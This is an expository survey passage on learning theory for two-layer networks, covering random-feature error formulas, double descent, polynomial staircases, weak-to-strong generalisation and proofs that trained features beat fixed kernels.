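With fixed features, theorists can often compute the test error itself, rather than a bound, which can be very loose and often leaves out constants. Training is then a linear regression on random functions of the input. Random-matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of large random matrices, gives the error in the limit where m, n and d all grow. The calculations need strong assumptions about the inputs, usually that they are Gaussian or uniformly distributed on a sphere.

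### A random feature is a noisy linear function

Take inputs of length √d in random directions, and first-layer weights θ_j of length 1. For large d, θ_j·x behaves like a standard Gaussian number G. Define

μ0 = E[σ(G)], μ1 = E[Gσ(G)], μ⋆² = E[σ(G)²] − μ0² − μ1².

For ReLU, μ0 = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and μ1 = 0.5. Since E[σ(G)²] is ½, μ⋆² is about 0.091 and μ⋆ about 0.301. Each feature then splits into three parts,

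σ(θ_j·x) = μ0 + μ1 θ_j·x + μ⋆ w_j,

where w_j is whatever the constant and the linear part miss. It has mean 0 and variance 1, and it is uncorrelated with θ_j·x.

The leftover w_j is not strictly noise, because x and θ_j determine it, but the leftovers of two different neurons are almost uncorrelated. Their correlation is of order (θ_j·θ_l)². Two random directions in d dimensions have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, so the correlation is about 1/d, or 0.01 for d = 100. Gaussian equivalence is the claim that replacing every w_j with an independent Gaussian number does not change the limiting test error. Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, proved it for ridge regression with m, n and d growing in proportion. In their simulations with d = 100 and n = 300, the Gaussian substitute also followed the theoretical curve closely.

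After the substitution, each of the m features is a linear combination of the d input coordinates plus its own noise term. A linear fit to these features can therefore recover only a linear function of x.

### The formula and its peak

Suppose the target is a linear function of squared size F₁² plus a nonlinear part of variance F⋆², and the labels also contain noise of variance τ². Mei and Montanari model the nonlinear part as a random function with no preferred direction. Measured against the noiseless target, the test error of random-feature ridge regression converges to

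F₁² B + (F⋆² + τ²) V + F⋆².

B and V are explicit functions of m/d, n/d, the ridge penalty and the activation's coefficients. Mei and Montanari find them by writing the error in terms of the determinant of a random matrix with m + n rows. They then remove one neuron or one example at a time to get two coupled equations for the matrix's eigenvalues.

The nonlinear part of the target adds F⋆² to the error because the model cannot fit it, and it also multiplies V because it acts like label noise for a linear fit. Mei and Montanari tested this on the target x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5, and on the targets x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2 without noise. The formula predicts the same error on fresh labels for all three, and the simulated errors nearly coincided.

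The general expressions for B and V are long, but as the penalty goes to zero, V simplifies to m/(n − m) when m < n and to V∞ + n/(m − n) when m > n, where V∞ is the value of V at infinite width. For ReLU and n = 3d, V∞ is 0.322, and B is 0.028 + 0.145 n/(m − n) when m > n. The table evaluates the formula for a linear target with F₁² = 1 and label noise of variance 0.5. Always predicting zero would give an error of 1.

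| Width m / examples n | B (error without noise) | V (noise multiplier) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.00 | 6.13 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 10.3 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| no limit | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

This shape, in which the error falls, climbs to a peak and then falls again, is called double descent. The peak is at the interpolation threshold m = n, where the model has just enough weights to fit every label. Only one set of output weights fits the data there, and it is usually very large, because the features barely vary in some directions and fitting the labels along those directions takes large weights. Beyond the threshold, many sets of weights fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest. Adding a feature cannot make the smallest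 solution larger, because the new weight can be zero. In the formulas of Mei and Montanari, the size of the weights rises until m = n, where the test error peaks, and then falls.

The B column shows that the peak occurs even without label noise. In ordinary linear regression on random inputs, the peak comes entirely from label noise. Here the leftovers w_j also make the features noisy, so fitting even noiseless labels takes huge weights near the threshold.

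The theorem holds for a fixed positive penalty, and the penalty goes to zero only after the dimension, sample size and number of features go to infinity. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the order of these limits doesn't matter, and simulations with a penalty of 10⁻⁸ agree with the formula.

### Why extra features do no harm

With many more neurons than examples, the entry of the kernel matrix K for two different training inputs is about μ0² + μ1² x_i·x_j/d, because the inputs are nearly orthogonal. The nonlinear part of the activation adds μ⋆² to each diagonal entry. This acts like a ridge penalty even when the explicit penalty is zero, an effect Mei and Montanari call self-induced regularisation. For ReLU, infinitely many random features without a penalty give the same predictions, in the limit, as ridge regression on the raw inputs with the kernel x_i·x_j/d and a constant μ⋆²/μ1² ≈ 0.363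 added to the diagonal.

The best constant for a linear target equals the ratio of noise to signal, (F⋆² + τ²)/F₁². If this ratio is below 0.363, the built-in penalty is already too strong. Any explicit penalty then increases the error, and fitting the noisy labels exactly is the best choice for a very wide model. In the table the ratio is 0.5, so a small explicit penalty lowers the error, but only from 0.189 to 0.186. At moderate widths the penalty matters much more. When Mei and Montanari tuned it separately for each width, the peak disappeared and the test error fell steadily as m grew.

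So the peak reflects a badly chosen penalty at a particular width, and a model with far more weights than examples can predict well while fitting noise. Both facts had puzzled people who worked with neural networks, and the random-feature model reproduces them with the first layer frozen. But it does so in a regime where its nonlinearity does not help. For a linear target, tuned ridge regression on the d raw inputs does at least as well at any width, because its ridge constant can be set directly. Double descent can therefore occur in a model that learns only linear functions, and the formula does not explain why a wide network should predict well on a task that requires a nonlinear one.

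### The polynomial staircase

Fixed features can learn a nonlinear function only if m and n grow faster than d. On the sphere, any target splits into uncorrelated parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on. There are about d^k/k! independent functions of degree k. For d = 100, the exact counts are 100 linear, 5,049 quadratic, 171,600 cubic and 4,416,225 quartic functions.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, determined which part of the target each model can fit when the inputs have dimension d. With unlimited data and a width m well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the random-feature model fits the part of the target up to degree ℓ, and its error is the squared norm of the rest. The tangent model fits one degree more, since it has md trainable first-layer weights. Its m output-layer features are left out because they add little. With n examples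 well between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), no kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs can fit more than degree ℓ, whatever the width. Ridge regression achieves degree ℓ.

Because m features span at most m dimensions, they can fit the full space of polynomials only up to some degree. The theorem is stronger because it applies to each individual target. Some m-dimensional spaces contain a given cubic function, but randomly chosen features almost never span one of them. The limit for kernels follows from the same result. A kernel predictor is Σ c_i k(x_i, x), and if k depends only on x_i·x, the training inputs act as random first-layer weights in a network with n neurons.

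The kernel table shows how ridge regression learns the components of degree up to ℓ. If degree k has total weight a_k in the kernel, each degree-k function has an eigenvalue of a_k divided by the number of such functions, and this eigenvalue appears in the table multiplied by n. For d = 100 and n = 100,000, that gives 1,000 a₁ for linear functions, about 20 a₂ for quadratic ones and only 0.6 a₃ for cubic ones. The higher-degree parts together form a multiple of the identity, which again acts as a penalty. Only the linear and quadratic parts stand out above it. Misiakiewicz and Montanari explain that, with no explicit penalty, the fitted function is a smooth low-degree polynomial plus narrow spikes through the noisy labels, and that the spikes contribute almost nothing to the test error.

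Since 100,000 is d^2.5, the theorems give the following degrees.

| Model with d = 100 | Limiting resource | Highest degree fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, unlimited data | 100,000 neurons | 2 |
| Tangent features, unlimited data | 100,000 neurons (10 million first-layer weights) | 3 |
| Any angle-based kernel, any width | 100,000 examples | 2 |

These are limits for d → ∞, and at d = 100 the steps are blurred. A formula by Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, shows by how much. Write ψ for the eigenvalue of each function. With unlimited data, solve

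Σ ψ/(ψ + ν) = m

for the number ν, where the sum runs over all functions of all degrees. The model then leaves a share ν/(ψ + ν) of each component unfitted. Suppose the activation gives equal total weight to the quadratic part, the cubic part and everything above. Then 100,000 random features leave about 9% of the quadratic part and 76% of the cubic part, instead of 0% and 100%. The tangent model in the table is even closer to its next step, as it has more than twice as many weights as there are quartic functions.

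How much these limits matter depends on the target. A single ReLU neuron has mean square 0.5 on such inputs, and its parts up to degree 2 account for all but 0.011. A kernel therefore predicts the neuron fairly well from 100,000 examples, but reducing the error to 0.005 requires fitting 4.4 million quartic functions. The target x₁³ − 3x₁ also depends on only one direction, but is much harder for a kernel. No angle-based kernel does better than predicting zero until n approaches d³. Plain ReLU features never learn it at any width, because max(0, z) is z/2 + |z|/2, a linear function plus an even one.

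Ghorbani and colleagues saw the staircase in simulations with a shifted ReLU. For d up to 100, random features predicted the difference between the sums of squares of the two halves of the coordinates no better than a constant did. The tangent model learned this function but failed on Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i). The error on this cubic target was much lower when they chose first-layer weights along the coordinate axes by hand and fitted only the output weights. This shows that good features exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Even a few gradient steps on the first layer can sometimes help, however.

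Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that when the width m, the sample size n and the powers of the input dimension d are well separated, the test error of random features is the larger of the error with unlimited data and the error with unlimited width. Once m is well above n, adding neurons does not change the test error. The error of the infinite-width kernel can also peak each time n passes d^ℓ/ℓ! for a new degree ℓ, if the noise is large or the kernel's built-in penalty is small.

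### Why the tangent model is harder

Each random feature σ(θ_j·x) has its own independently drawn θ_j, so the columns of the random-feature matrix are independent once the inputs are fixed. The tangent features σ′(θ_j·x)x_k come in blocks of d that share the same θ_j, so a proof has to track the dependence within each block. Ghorbani and colleagues also need extra conditions on the activation's derivative.

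Controlling the kernel matrix is not enough either, because the test error also depends on the finite-width kernel between new inputs and the training points, and on its square averaged over new inputs. Misiakiewicz and Montanari show that if md exceeds n by logarithmic factors and n is not close to d², d³ or a higher integer power of d, the test errors of the tangent model and the infinite-width kernel differ by at most about √(n/(md)), multiplied by the size of the labels and logarithmic factors. So for the test error too, n should be compared with md rather than m. For m = 100,000 neurons, n = 100,000 examples and d = 100, √(n/(md)) is 0.1.

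The tangent model also has a computational advantage. Evaluating either model takes about md operations, but the tangent model has md trainable weights and the random-feature model has only m.

### Where the Gaussian substitute fails

Independent Gaussian noise is a good substitute for the nonlinear part of the features only while m and n are much smaller than d². When they reach about d², the quadratic part of the features becomes learnable. Gaussian equivalence sometimes still works at that scale if it uses a Gaussian vector with matching means and covariances.

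*When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared two targets in 50 dimensions, fitted with ReLU random features on 1,250 examples. One target was a polynomial in a single direction of the input, and the other was a random polynomial with parts of the same size. The Gaussian model predicts the same error for both. Its prediction was correct for the random polynomial, but for the single-direction polynomial it was correct only when both the training loss and the test loss were squared errors. It was wrong when training used a hinge loss or when test error was the share of misclassified examples.

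To see why, suppose the target is a quadratic function of G, the input's component in one direction. The fitted prediction is then a multiple of G² − 1 plus Gaussian noise, so its distribution has a long tail on one side only. The Gaussian model matches the means and covariances, which determine the squared errors, but the misclassification rate depends on the whole distribution. Wen and colleagues repair the model by keeping the component along the target's direction as it is and replacing only the rest by Gaussian noise. They prove that the repaired model gives the correct training and test errors when m and n grow like d². The polynomial staircase concerns squared error, so this failure does not affect it.

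### Learning curves for real images

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, since they vary far more along some directions in pixel space than others. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) adjust for this in *Predicting Kernel Regression Learning Curves from Only Raw Data Statistics*. They predict learning curves for the image datasets CIFAR-5m, SVHN and ImageNet using only the covariance matrix of the inputs and a decomposition of the target into polynomials.

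First, Karkada and colleagues find the directions of greatest variance and the variances γ_i along them. Next, they assume that the kernel's eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials (the natural orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data) in those directions. A product with degree a_i in direction i has the eigenvalue

c × γ₁^(a₁) × γ₂^(a₂) × …,

where c depends only on the kernel and the total degree. Known formulas then turn the eigenvalues and the target's components into a test error for each n, without anyone building a kernel table.

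The eigenvalues determine the order of learning, which can differ from the order on the sphere. If γ₁ = 0.5 and γ₂ = 0.01 and c is the same for degrees 1 and 2, the quadratic function of the first direction has eigenvalue 0.25 and the linear function of the second has eigenvalue 0.01, so the kernel learns the quadratic function long before the linear one. When all the variances are equal, each extra degree divides the eigenvalue by about d, as on the sphere.

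Karkada and colleagues proved the eigenvalue formula only for Gaussian inputs and limiting cases of the kernel. For images the formula is an approximation, which they checked against measured eigenvalues and learning curves, including the constants. They also found that networks whose features change during training learned the polynomials of CIFAR-5m in the predicted order. The formula may therefore be of some use beyond fixed features, although the order of learning is weak evidence of how many examples a network needs, and kernels and trained networks can still perform differently on structured images.

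### A student that surpasses its teacher

Weak-to-strong generalisation, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2024, occurs when a strong model trained only on the outputs of a weaker teacher becomes more accurate than the teacher. Oliveira and Paquette study it with random features. Their teacher has m neurons and unlimited correct data, so its only source of error is its limited width. The student is infinitely wide and trains by gradient flow on the teacher's outputs.

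How much the student can gain follows from the geometry of least squares. Let the target have mean square 1 and the teacher have error ε. The teacher is the projection of the target onto the space of its m features, so it equals 1 − ε times the target plus a spurious part of mean square ε − ε². If the student copied only the target component, its error would be ε². With ε = 0.1, the teacher's output is 0.9 times the target plus a spurious part of mean square 0.09, and removing that part reduces the error from 0.1 to 0.01.

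Early stopping does roughly this, because the student learns components with large eigenvalues first, and each extra degree takes about d times longer. The teacher's errors are mostly of high degree, close to the limit of what its features can represent. If training stops after the student has learned the components up to the target's degree but before it reaches these errors, the student doesn't learn most of them. If training continues forever, the student reproduces the teacher exactly.

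For a target of a single degree k that the activation can represent, and a teacher of width d^α with α > k, Oliveira and Paquette find a teacher error of order d^(k−α) and a student error of order the square of that. For a quadratic target and a teacher of width d³, these are 1/d and 1/d². They also prove that no stopping time can improve on the square of the teacher error. These results concern formulas that assume Gaussian equivalence for the teacher's features, an assumption they did not prove for this two-stage training. Simulations in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions matched the formulas closely.

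The gain shrinks when the target mixes degrees. If m = d⁵ and a mainly quadratic target has a quartic part of size d⁻⁵, the student must train long enough to learn the quartic part, and by then it has also fitted some of the teacher's error in that part. The best student error is then of order ε^(5/3). If most of the teacher's error comes from a component it is too narrow to represent, no stopping time reduces the error by more than a constant factor.

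A student can also outperform its teacher without early stopping. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) proves that in ridge regression a student can compensate for a teacher whose penalty is too small, and can also outperform the teacher when its own penalty suits the target better. The paper finds a further mechanism in a nonlinear model, where the student learns the easy features from the teacher and already has the hard ones from its own pre-training, which has no counterpart in models with frozen random features.

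## Proofs that learned features beat fixed ones

The error formulas for random features and kernels show which targets fixed features miss, but not whether gradient descent would find better features. A separation proof must show, for the same targets and input distribution (usually Gaussian), that every fixed-feature method fails unless it uses impractically many features or samples, and that a network with a trained first layer succeeds. A single fixed feature equal to the target would fit it perfectly, so the proof must also rule out features chosen with the target in mind. Either the features are drawn at random with no preferred direction, or one set of features has to work for a whole class of targets.

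### A single neuron that fixed features cannot fit

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, took about the simplest nonlinear target there is, one ReLU neuron max(0, θ*·x + b) on standard Gaussian inputs. Their fixed features f_j can be almost anything, including random neurons, deep networks with random weights and similarities to training points, as long as no feature is exponentially large. The predictor is Σ u_j f_j(x) with m features, where the weights u_j absorb the factor α/m. If its mean squared error is at most 1/50, then with high probability

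m × max|u_j| ≥ exp(cd) / (200 d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight must therefore be exponential in d. If the features begin with a random linear map of the input, as in a randomly initialised network, this holds for every direction of θ*. For arbitrary features, the theorem guarantees only that some bad neuron exists.

The proof uses a zigzag function ψ that rises and falls between −1 and 1 with period 4. About 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction θ and differ only in their biases add up to ψ(θ·x). With |θ| = d = 100, θ·x has a standard deviation of 100, so the zigzag goes through about 50 periods within one standard deviation of zero. Turning θ slightly scrambles this pattern, so zigzags in different directions are almost uncorrelated, and no single function can correlate with many of them. For any fixed function h, the square of the average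 of h(x)ψ(θ·x) over the inputs, averaged over all directions of θ, is at most 20 exp(−cd) times the mean square of h.

The zigzag itself has a mean square of at least 1/6. Expanding the squared error of the predictor shows that it is at least

1/6 − 2 Σ |u_j| |average of f_j ψ|,

and these averages are exponentially small. The error therefore stays near 1/6 unless m × max|u_j| is exponentially large. If the features could fit every neuron in the zigzag, adding up the fits would reproduce the zigzag, so they must fail on at least one of these neurons.

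The errors of the 6d² fits also add up, so the argument excludes only errors that shrink as d grows. To state the result with a constant error of 1/50, Yehudai and Shamir scale the target up. Their theorems use |θ*| = d³, although the paper's introduction gives d², and the bias b can be as large as 6d⁴ + 1. Dividing everything by d³ turns the target into a neuron of length 1 and the permitted error into 1/(50d⁶), which is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ for d = 100. The theorem is therefore compatible with kernels fitting a unit-length neuron fairly well, as they do, but it excludes high precision with resources polynomial in d.

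Earlier proofs showed that gradient-based training of a single neuron learns such a target. Most of them omit the bias, which the lower bound relies on, but Yehudai and Shamir believe this is not a real obstacle.

A milder version of the problem appears even with a linear target θ*·x. A predictor built from m random features θ_j·x can use only directions in the span of the θ_j, which on average captures a fraction m/d of the squared norm of θ*. When m ≤ d/2, the error is almost certainly at least a quarter of the target's mean square. Fitting a linear function directly avoids this limit.

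Yehudai and Shamir also prove that stochastic gradient descent on a wide network learns polynomials of degree k, by showing that it does nearly as well as random features. The required width contains the factor (12d)^(12k²), which is polynomial in d for fixed k but is already about 10²⁵ for d = 10 and k = 1.

### Removing the condition on the weights

The lower bound does not rule out fitting the neuron with a moderate number of features whose enormous weights nearly cancel. Yehudai and Shamir conjectured that such large weights do not help, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020) proved it in *Approximate is Good Enough*. Some ReLU neurons with |θ*| at most of order d³ require exponentially many fixed features, whatever the output weights.

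Their argument counts dimensions, so the bound doesn't depend on the size of the weights. Suppose a class contains t uncorrelated functions of mean square 1. Any m features span a space of at most m dimensions, and the squared lengths of the t functions' projections onto that space add up to at most m. The average squared error over the class is therefore at least 1 − m/t. Kamath and colleagues extend this to functions that are only nearly uncorrelated, such as the zigzags. The same bound applies to any kernel method trained on n examples, with n in place of m, because its predictor is a linear combination of the n functions k(x_i, x).

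Parities are the clearest example. A parity is the product of some subset of d coordinates that each equal +1 or −1, and all 2^d parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. For d = 30, bringing the average error across all parities down to ½ takes about 537 million fixed features. Gradient-based training has trouble with general parities too, so proving that networks beat kernels requires parities of a few coordinates, which trained networks can learn.

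These proofs concern squared error. If a similar bound for the share of misclassified examples grew faster than any polynomial for an explicit class, it would show that small two-layer threshold circuits cannot compute certain explicit functions. Proving this was a long-standing open problem when Kamath and colleagues wrote, and they suggest it as a reason most separations concern regression. They prove a weaker result for classification. When the label is a single unknown coordinate out of d, fixed features need on the order of d examples, while a direct search needs only on the order of log d.

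### Three ways to fit a quadratic function

For a quadratic target, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, derived the error of all three training methods on the same problem. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is

Σ c_i (v_i·x)² + constant, with i running from 1 to d,

where the v_i are perpendicular directions of length 1 and the coefficients c_i are at least zero. The activation is quadratic and data are unlimited, so only the width m limits the fit. Write ρ = m/d, and let

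s = (Σ c_i)² / (d Σ c_i²),

which is 1 when all the coefficients are equal and 1/d when only one differs from zero. As m and d grow in proportion, the errors as shares of the target's variance are as follows.

- Random features: 1 − sρ/(1 + ρ)
- Tangent features: (1 − ρ)² + sρ(1 − ρ) for ρ < 1, and 0 for larger ρ
- Trained network: the share of Σ c_i² that lies outside the m largest coefficients

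In their simulations, Ghorbani and colleagues drew the coefficients from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which gives s = ½. The formulas then yield these errors.

| m/d | Random features | Tangent features | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

With m of order d, random features can learn only the part of the target proportional to |x|², because all other quadratic functions depend on particular directions and the features are spread evenly over all directions. Even as m/d goes to infinity, an error of 1 − s remains. This error would vanish if the first-layer weights were drawn from a Gaussian whose variance along each v_i was proportional to c_i, but choosing that distribution requires knowing the target.

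A tangent feature multiplies θ_j·x by any linear function of x. The tangent model can therefore fit every quadratic term that involves at least one direction in the span of the θ_j. That span is random, so for m < d it covers the important directions no better than the others. At m = d it covers the whole space and the error is zero.

A trained network with m quadratic neurons best fits a quadratic target by learning the m squared terms with the largest coefficients. A single trained neuron can fit the target (v·x)² − 1 exactly, while the tangent model with m = d/2 still has an error of about 25%. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent finds the best network. Every other stationary point of the loss has a direction of downward curvature, so training from a random start does not settle there.

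The proof fixes the output weights at 1 and uses a fresh example at each of infinitely many tiny steps, so it doesn't show how many examples training needs. The simulations, in 450 dimensions, used 200,000 steps of 100 examples each and closely matched the formulas. On this problem, training the features reduces the width needed, and the advantage over the tangent model ends at m = d. Ghorbani and colleagues expect the advantage to persist at larger widths for higher-degree targets, which the tangent model cannot fit with m of order d.

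The same pattern appears when the task is to tell apart two Gaussian classes with mean zero and different covariances. This result compares the best possible networks and does not prove that training reaches them.

### One large step on the first layer

Training the features briefly can be enough to outperform a kernel method. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) analysed a single gradient step on the first layer, followed by a ridge fit of the output weights on fresh data. They assumed Gaussian inputs and α = 1, with the width, the number of examples and the input dimension growing in proportion. Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi introduced a similar procedure the same year.

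The starting output is close to zero, so each training error is roughly the label itself. With a step size η in the units of Ba and colleagues, the step moves neuron j by

(η/√m) u_j × (1/n) Σ y_i σ′(θ_j·x_i) x_i.

If we replace σ′ by its average, the coefficient μ1 of the activation's linear part, neuron j moves by (η/√m) μ1 u_j β, where β = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i. Every neuron moves along the line of β, some forwards and some backwards. Ba and colleagues prove that the rest of the gradient is comparatively small.

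The vector β estimates the linear part of the target. Its sampling noise has a squared length of about d/n times the mean square of the labels. If the labels have mean square 1, half of it from the linear part, and n = 10d, the cosine between β and the true direction is about √(0.5/0.6) = 0.91. In 1,000 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and the true one typically has a magnitude of about 0.03.

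The step size determines how much this helps. The weights θ_j have length about 1 and move by about η/√m. When η is of order 1, the ridge fit improves on the untrained features but never beats the best linear function of the input. When η is of order √m, each weight vector moves by an amount comparable to its length, and the features become nonlinear functions of β·x with different slopes. The output layer can then fit a curve in that direction. For some single-index targets (functions of the form g(v·x)), the error falls below the variance of the target's nonlinear part. Random features, tangent features and rotation-invariant kernels cannot get below that variance with n of order d.

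### What a second step adds

One step can learn only one direction, and only if the target has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out what a second step adds. Let the step sizes be m^p and m^q, with p and q between 0 and ½. The second step adds

q / (½ − p), rounded down,

new directions, up to a limit set by the degree of the activation. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4 there are two. If p + q is below ½ there are none, and two steps on the same data amount to one longer step.

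The new directions have the form (1/n) Σ y_i (β·x_i)^k x_i, because after the first step σ′ depends on powers of β·x. Whether they contain new information about the target depends on the data. If both steps use the same examples, β contains a contribution from example i, so β·x_i includes the term (d/n) y_i. For k = 2, the sum therefore contains y_i³.

Reusing the same examples in the second step makes the target y = z³ − 3z learnable, where z = v·x. The label is uncorrelated with z, so one step does not find v. But the average of z y³ is 324, so the cubed label is correlated with z and gives information about v. If the second step uses fresh examples, y_i does not appear in β, and the alignment with v goes to zero for every k.

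Moniri and Hassani confirmed this in simulations with 40,000 examples, d = 14,000 dimensions and 20,000 neurons. The weights aligned with v when the network reused its data but not when it used fresh data. An angle-based kernel would need about d³ examples, or 2.7 trillion. Their theorem covers the alignment of the weights but not the test error after the two steps.

### The exponent that sets the number of examples

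The difficulty of learning a single-index target g(v·x) by gradient descent depends largely on its information exponent κ. This is the degree of the first Hermite polynomial, from the list z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on, that appears in the expansion of g. A ReLU neuron has κ = 1, and z³ − 3z has κ = 3.

A rough calculation shows how the number of examples needed depends on κ. At the start of training, θ·v is about 1/√d. The average gradient pulls a neuron towards v with a strength proportional to (θ·v)^(κ−1), or about d^(−(κ−1)/2). The noise in a gradient averaged over n examples has length about √(d/n). The pull exceeds the noise once n is larger than order d^κ, which is also the number of examples that Moniri and Hassani cite for learning from one step.

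For a target that is only the degree-κ polynomial, this is no better than an angle-based kernel, which also needs order d^κ examples. One step helps when g also has higher-degree parts. For example, the target z + (z³ − 3z) has κ = 1, so its direction can be learned from order d examples, and the remaining fit is one-dimensional. A kernel needs order d³ examples to fit the cubic part. In 100 dimensions, the one-step method needs a few hundred or a few thousand examples, while the kernel needs a million.

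κ matters less when training reuses data. Moniri and Hassani cite work in which networks much narrower than d, trained by variants of gradient descent that reuse batches, learn some targets with no linear part from about d examples, up to logarithmic factors.

### Parities and staircases

The exclusive-or (XOR) of the signs of two coordinates has no linear part either. In *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin* (2026), Braun and Imaizumi prove that ordinary stochastic gradient descent on both layers learns this function from Gaussian inputs. They use a ReLU network with α = 1, small initial weights and a fresh batch of somewhat more than d examples at each step.

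While the output is still small, the neurons hardly affect one another. The component of each neuron along its useful direction grows by a factor of about 1 + 0.25η per step, and the competing component does not. Neurons with positive output weights turn towards (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in the two relevant coordinates, and those with negative output weights turn towards (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The four groups then grow at nearly the same rate, and together they approximately compute a multiple of |x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|, which has the right sign everywhere.

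The guarantee is weak because many Gaussian inputs lie close to the boundary. The expected loss is at most a constant times 1/√(ln ln d), and this factor is still 0.62 in a million dimensions. But inputs more than a fixed distance from the boundary get the right label with high probability.

Kamath and colleagues use a counting argument to show that any fixed-feature method needs at least order d^k features and order d^k examples to learn a parity of k coordinates out of d. A network can do better because the product of k signs is a zigzag function of their sum, which about k ReLU neurons with biases can represent. Bach's bound for such networks implies that, for fixed k, training with a variation-norm penalty needs only order d examples, provided that it finds the minimiser.

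Mean-field Langevin dynamics finds the minimiser of its penalised loss, but the guarantee on its run time is poor. Weight decay of strength a and noise of strength ν leave each irrelevant weight with a variance of about ν/a. Over d coordinates, these weights add noise of variance dν/a to θ·x, which flattens the zigzag unless ν is at most of order a/d. The worst-case slowdown is exponential in 1/ν, and so in d. For d = 100, with a and the variation of the loss gradient both of order 1, the slowdown is a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Braun and Imaizumi also note that mean-field analyses, including one by Suzuki and colleagues from 2023, typically need very wide networks and long training.

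Staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with coordinates of ±1, are easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ alone. The gradient for weight k of a neuron is the average of y σ′(θ·x) x_k. When the weights start near zero, σ′ barely depends on the relevant coordinates, and for the staircase this average is clearly nonzero only for k = 1. Once the neuron has weight on x₁, σ′ depends on x₁, so the term x₁x₂ produces a gradient for the second weight. The third weight follows in the same way. For x₁x₂x₃ alone, all three averages start near zero, so no weight grows first to help the others. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz made this precise in 2022 with the merged-staircase property, a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for learning functions of a few coordinates from order d examples in the mean-field regime.

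The costs look quite different when samples, width and time are separate.

| Target and method | Examples | Width | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of k coordinates, fixed features | order d^k | order d^k | one linear fit |
| Parity of k coordinates, mean-field Langevin | order d | exponential in d in early bounds, smaller in later ones | exponential in d in the worst case |
| XOR of two Gaussian coordinates, both layers trained | d times a power of ln d | polynomial in d | a power of ln d steps |
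| Single-index target with a linear part, one large step | order d | order d | one step and a ridge fit |

### How fair the comparison is

The target functions in these proofs depend on one or a few directions of a high-dimensional input, and neurons that move during training can exploit this structure. The theorems therefore prove that learned features do better on some tasks, but not that natural images or text resemble those tasks.

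Another concern is how the networks are trained. Ba and colleagues update the first layer once with the output weights frozen, then fit the output weights on new data. Braun and Imaizumi object that training one layer at a time does not match practice and may even fail to generalise. Moniri and Hassani, who also freeze the output weights, reply that layer-wise training is common in modern optimisation. The XOR theorem shows that the advantage of learned features does not depend on layer-wise training, although the theorem still assumes small starting weights and fresh data at every step.

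The comparison is also unfair to kernels because a kernel does not have to stay fixed. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Hyper-Kernel Ridge Regression* (Huang, Labarrière and colleagues, 2025) uses the kernel k(Ax, Ax′), where the matrix A maps the input to a few dimensions, and learns A together with the ridge coefficients. If the target depends on s unknown directions, the number of examples needed grows exponentially in s divided by the smoothness of the target, but only polynomially in the input dimension d. The method can also choose s by testing on held-out data.

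This removes much of the gap, but the objective is not convex in A, which brings back the difficulty that networks have. Huang and colleagues prove only that their algorithms converge to a critical point, while the sample bound is for the global minimiser.

The Recursive Feature Machine, an earlier adaptive kernel, updates A without gradient descent. It fits a kernel predictor, measures how steeply the prediction changes in each direction at the training points, rescales the inputs to emphasize the steep directions, and fits again. For a target g(v·x), the gradient always points along v, so if the gradient estimates are accurate, the rescaled kernel depends only on v·x.

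### A target that defeats one adaptive kernel

This rescaling is the same for all inputs, which is a weakness when different inputs need different features. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) use data with K clusters in 2K dimensions. The first K coordinates identify the cluster. In cluster c, the answer is g(x_(K+c)), so each cluster has its own relevant coordinate.

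Averaged over clusters, the target is equally steep in all K relevant coordinates. Even if the Recursive Feature Machine is given the exact average slopes, its kernel weights these K coordinates equally. The degree-k part of the target then lies in a space of about K^k dimensions, and a kernel trained on K^A examples fails to learn any part of degree above A. A bounded, non-constant g has parts of arbitrarily high degree, so with any number of examples polynomial in K, the error does not go to zero as K grows.

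A two-layer ReLU network avoids this by giving each cluster its own neurons, which use the first K coordinates to cancel out on all other clusters. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that order K⁷ examples are enough for its error to go to zero. For K = 50 that is about 8 × 10¹¹ examples, though their networks did well in experiments with only 500,000.

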